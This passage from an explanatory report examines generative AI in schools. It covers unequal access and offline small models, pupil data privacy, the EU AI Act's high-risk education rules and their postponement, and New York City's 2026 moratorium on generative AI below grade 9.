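High-income countries accounted for 60% of the world's use of generative AI in 2025, up from 55% a year earlier. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%. The OECD sees a widening digital divide, though it notes that the figures may miss people who run AI offline. Isotani estimates that only 15% of people in low-income communities have stable internet access. If past trends continue, he expects them to take about a century to catch up with richer communities.

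Isotani's proposed solution is small language models that run on a phone without an internet connection. A rich family whose child is struggling can pay for a tutor, a psychologist and a careers adviser. He would like poorer pupils to have a small AI assistant for each of these roles, working with the adults who look after them.

The technology was not ready when he spoke to the OECD. In a test in January 2025, a small model took more than a minute to answer a spoken question. Small models also invented words and made more factual mistakes than large ones. Most importantly for learning, they nearly always just gave the answer when the team asked them to teach by the Socratic method. Newer small models may do better, but a pupil who can afford only a model like those tested gets the kind of chatbot the OECD warns about.

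The OECD's warning also complicates the argument for equal access. If students often use general-purpose chatbots to avoid the effort of learning, wider access won't necessarily reduce inequality. In the PISA survey, students who used no AI for schoolwork tended to come from poorer families, and some of them may have learned more by not using it.

Students with equal access to a chatbot may not benefit equally. In the Nigerian trial, students from better-off families and those with better previous results gained most, although everyone in the programme used the same chatbot. Gašević and Yan also describe a study by Lehmann and colleagues in which a ChatGPT-based programming tutor had no overall effect on learning but widened the gap between students who already knew a lot and those who didn't.

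### What a pupil's chats reveal

Sami's fractions program stores his answers and an estimate of his ability in each skill, but a chatbot may store much more. While getting help with an essay about his family, Sami might mention that his parents are separating, that he takes medicine for ADHD and that he is afraid of a boy in his class. Removing his name from the record wouldn't protect him much if he had also mentioned his school, his street and his football team.

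If Sami uses a free chatbot at home, the company that runs it receives the conversation, and his school has no say in the terms. If the school provides the tool, two companies may receive his messages, because many educational tools run on another company's model.

Sami's teacher may also be able to read his chats, as teachers can on Singapore's national platform and in a Dutch prototype in the OECD report. This can help a teacher notice a misunderstanding or a child in trouble. But some students in the essay-revision experiment found a chatbot easier to ask than a human expert, partly because it wouldn't judge them. Sami might ask fewer questions if he knew his teacher could see them.

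The OECD suggests that AI tutors could use past conversations to build a profile of each learner, revisit old misconceptions and adjust the difficulty. Keeping such profiles makes it harder to comply with European data protection law, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary.

A school could reduce the conflict by keeping the estimates and deleting the conversations. The software needs Sami's 97% on adding fractions to choose his next problem, but it doesn't need information about his parents. This works less well for a tutor that is supposed to remember how he explained his reasoning last week, and it doesn't solve the problem of the free chatbot at home.

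England's Department for Education is collecting anonymised pupil assessments, along with lesson plans and curriculum guidance, so that developers can train AI models for English schools. The resulting tools could suit the curriculum better, but some written work is hard to anonymise.

In TALIS, around four in ten teachers agreed that AI may compromise data privacy and security. Far more agreed that it lets students pass off work as their own, perhaps because teachers see copied homework but may never find out what happened to a pupil's data.

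At a minimum, the OECD wants educational AI tools to produce safe and age-appropriate content, protect users' data, limit bias as far as possible, and be transparent and explainable. The last requirement will be hard for chatbots to meet. A teacher can trace Sami's 97% back to four answers and three assumptions, but nobody can explain in comparable detail why a language model gave a particular hint.

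### School rules in late 2026

| | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Do not enter personal or sensitive data into generative AI | National guidance, as of January 2026 |
| France | Permitted uses, with conditions on data protection, transparency and responsibility for teaching | National framework issued in 2025, as of January 2026 |
| European Union | Extra duties for AI used in admissions, assessment, placement and exam monitoring | Law in force, but these duties start on 2 December 2027 |
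| New York City | No generative AI for pupils to use at school before grade 9 | Policy for the 2026–27 school year |

Japan's guidance directly addresses the privacy problem, since a company can't reuse data it never received. It should work well for a teacher about to paste a class list into a chatbot. It is harder for a child to follow, because the child has to notice that a story about a grandmother's illness is personal data.

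Besides data, France's framework covers what teachers and pupils may use generative AI for and on what conditions. Pupils can use Pix, an online platform, to learn about prompts, how the systems work and what happens to data. The government is developing its own "sovereign AI" to help teachers plan lessons, which could reduce how much information schools send to foreign companies.

Outright bans are unusual in Europe. The OECD cites a 2025 survey of 23 countries in which restrictions mostly applied to particular tools or situations, such as exams. Some countries also limit AI use indirectly, through their rules on devices.

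### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act regulates AI according to risk. Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, lists the four uses in education that the Act treats as high-risk: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating learning outcomes, deciding what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests.

On a strict reading, the second category could include almost any adaptive tutor, because it covers evaluations that "steer the learning process". The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives narrower examples. A learning assistant is high-risk if a teacher uses its reports to help decide pupils' grades. A learning companion for pupils with autism, dyslexia or ADHD is not high-risk as long as nobody uses it for grading or assessment, even if it adapts the material to each pupil and informs the teacher's lessons.

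By these examples, Sami's fractions program would become high-risk if his teacher were meant to use its estimates for his final grade. Software that recommends a special education placement is also high-risk. This is reassuring because such software might analyse a child's IQ tests, behaviour and medical history.

The examples are not definitive. *AI Act Update* (2026), by the international law firm Skadden, reports that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI were open for consultation until 23 June. Skadden describes the guidelines as not strictly binding but likely to influence how regulators enforce the law.

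*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties for education and the other uses on the same list to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. Systems already on the market by that date in December 2027 will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, which probably include most state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened the Act's requirement on staff training. Organisations that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas before they had to ensure it.

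The EU AI Act's ban on AI that infers pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025. EU data protection law also covers pupils' chats, whether or not the Act classes the tool as high-risk. The European Commission has updated its non-binding advice to teachers on AI and pupils' data to take account of generative AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

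The high-risk rules do little to address the OECD's main concern. They are meant to protect pupils from unfair decisions about their education, so they don't cover a student who has ChatGPT write all her homework.

### New York City's moratorium

New York City went further than any of these governments in September 2026, when it banned pupils below grade 9, which usually starts at age 14, from using generative AI at school. The ban lasts one school year. Los Angeles announced a moratorium in the same week, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Both districts had blocked ChatGPT soon after its release in 2022, but by the following summer they were moving towards allowing it.

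In *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. The main trials mostly support him. The clearest gains at this age came from the trial in Sierra Leone, which Google helped fund, and the small gains in Tennessee may not have come from the AI tutor. Tutor CoPilot helped younger pupils, but only their tutors used it.

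Much of the best evidence of harm, however, comes from older students. The Turkish pupils were in grades 9 to 11, and New York still allows some AI in those grades. The Chinese homework study better supports starting with younger pupils, because junior high school students lost more than senior high school students.

The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, sets out the details in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. The moratorium covers only generative AI, so an adaptive program like Sami's could stay, subject to the new screen-time limits. Pupils with disabilities keep any assistive technology listed in their individual education plans, and English learners keep the tools they need.

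High school students must complete two 45-minute lessons on AI. Some can also use AI in career courses or in one of five pilot programmes, mostly for 15 to 45 minutes a week. One pilot, the tool Edia, is for use in class and "never homework".

New York still lets teachers plan lessons with AI, but staff may not use it for grading, monitoring behaviour or deciding on placements. The EU will allow some of these uses if the system meets the high-risk requirements.

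State law requires every company that handles pupils' data to sign an agreement with the city, explain what it collects and meet recognised security standards. The city's review of new tools covers only privacy and security so far, although Samuels wants to add bias and effectiveness. A tool could pass without any evidence that pupils learn from it, but the OECD thinks such evidence should be a minimum condition for adoption.

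The moratorium's biggest weakness is that it applies only at school. The Chinese students' losses came with using AI for homework, and a 13-year-old in New York can still do that on a phone. The city could reduce the problem by having pupils do more graded work in class, but the policy doesn't require this.

A panel of students, parents, teachers and experts is due to recommend next steps in April 2027. The panel will have trouble judging whether the moratorium helped, because it began in all the city's schools at once, leaving none to compare them with.
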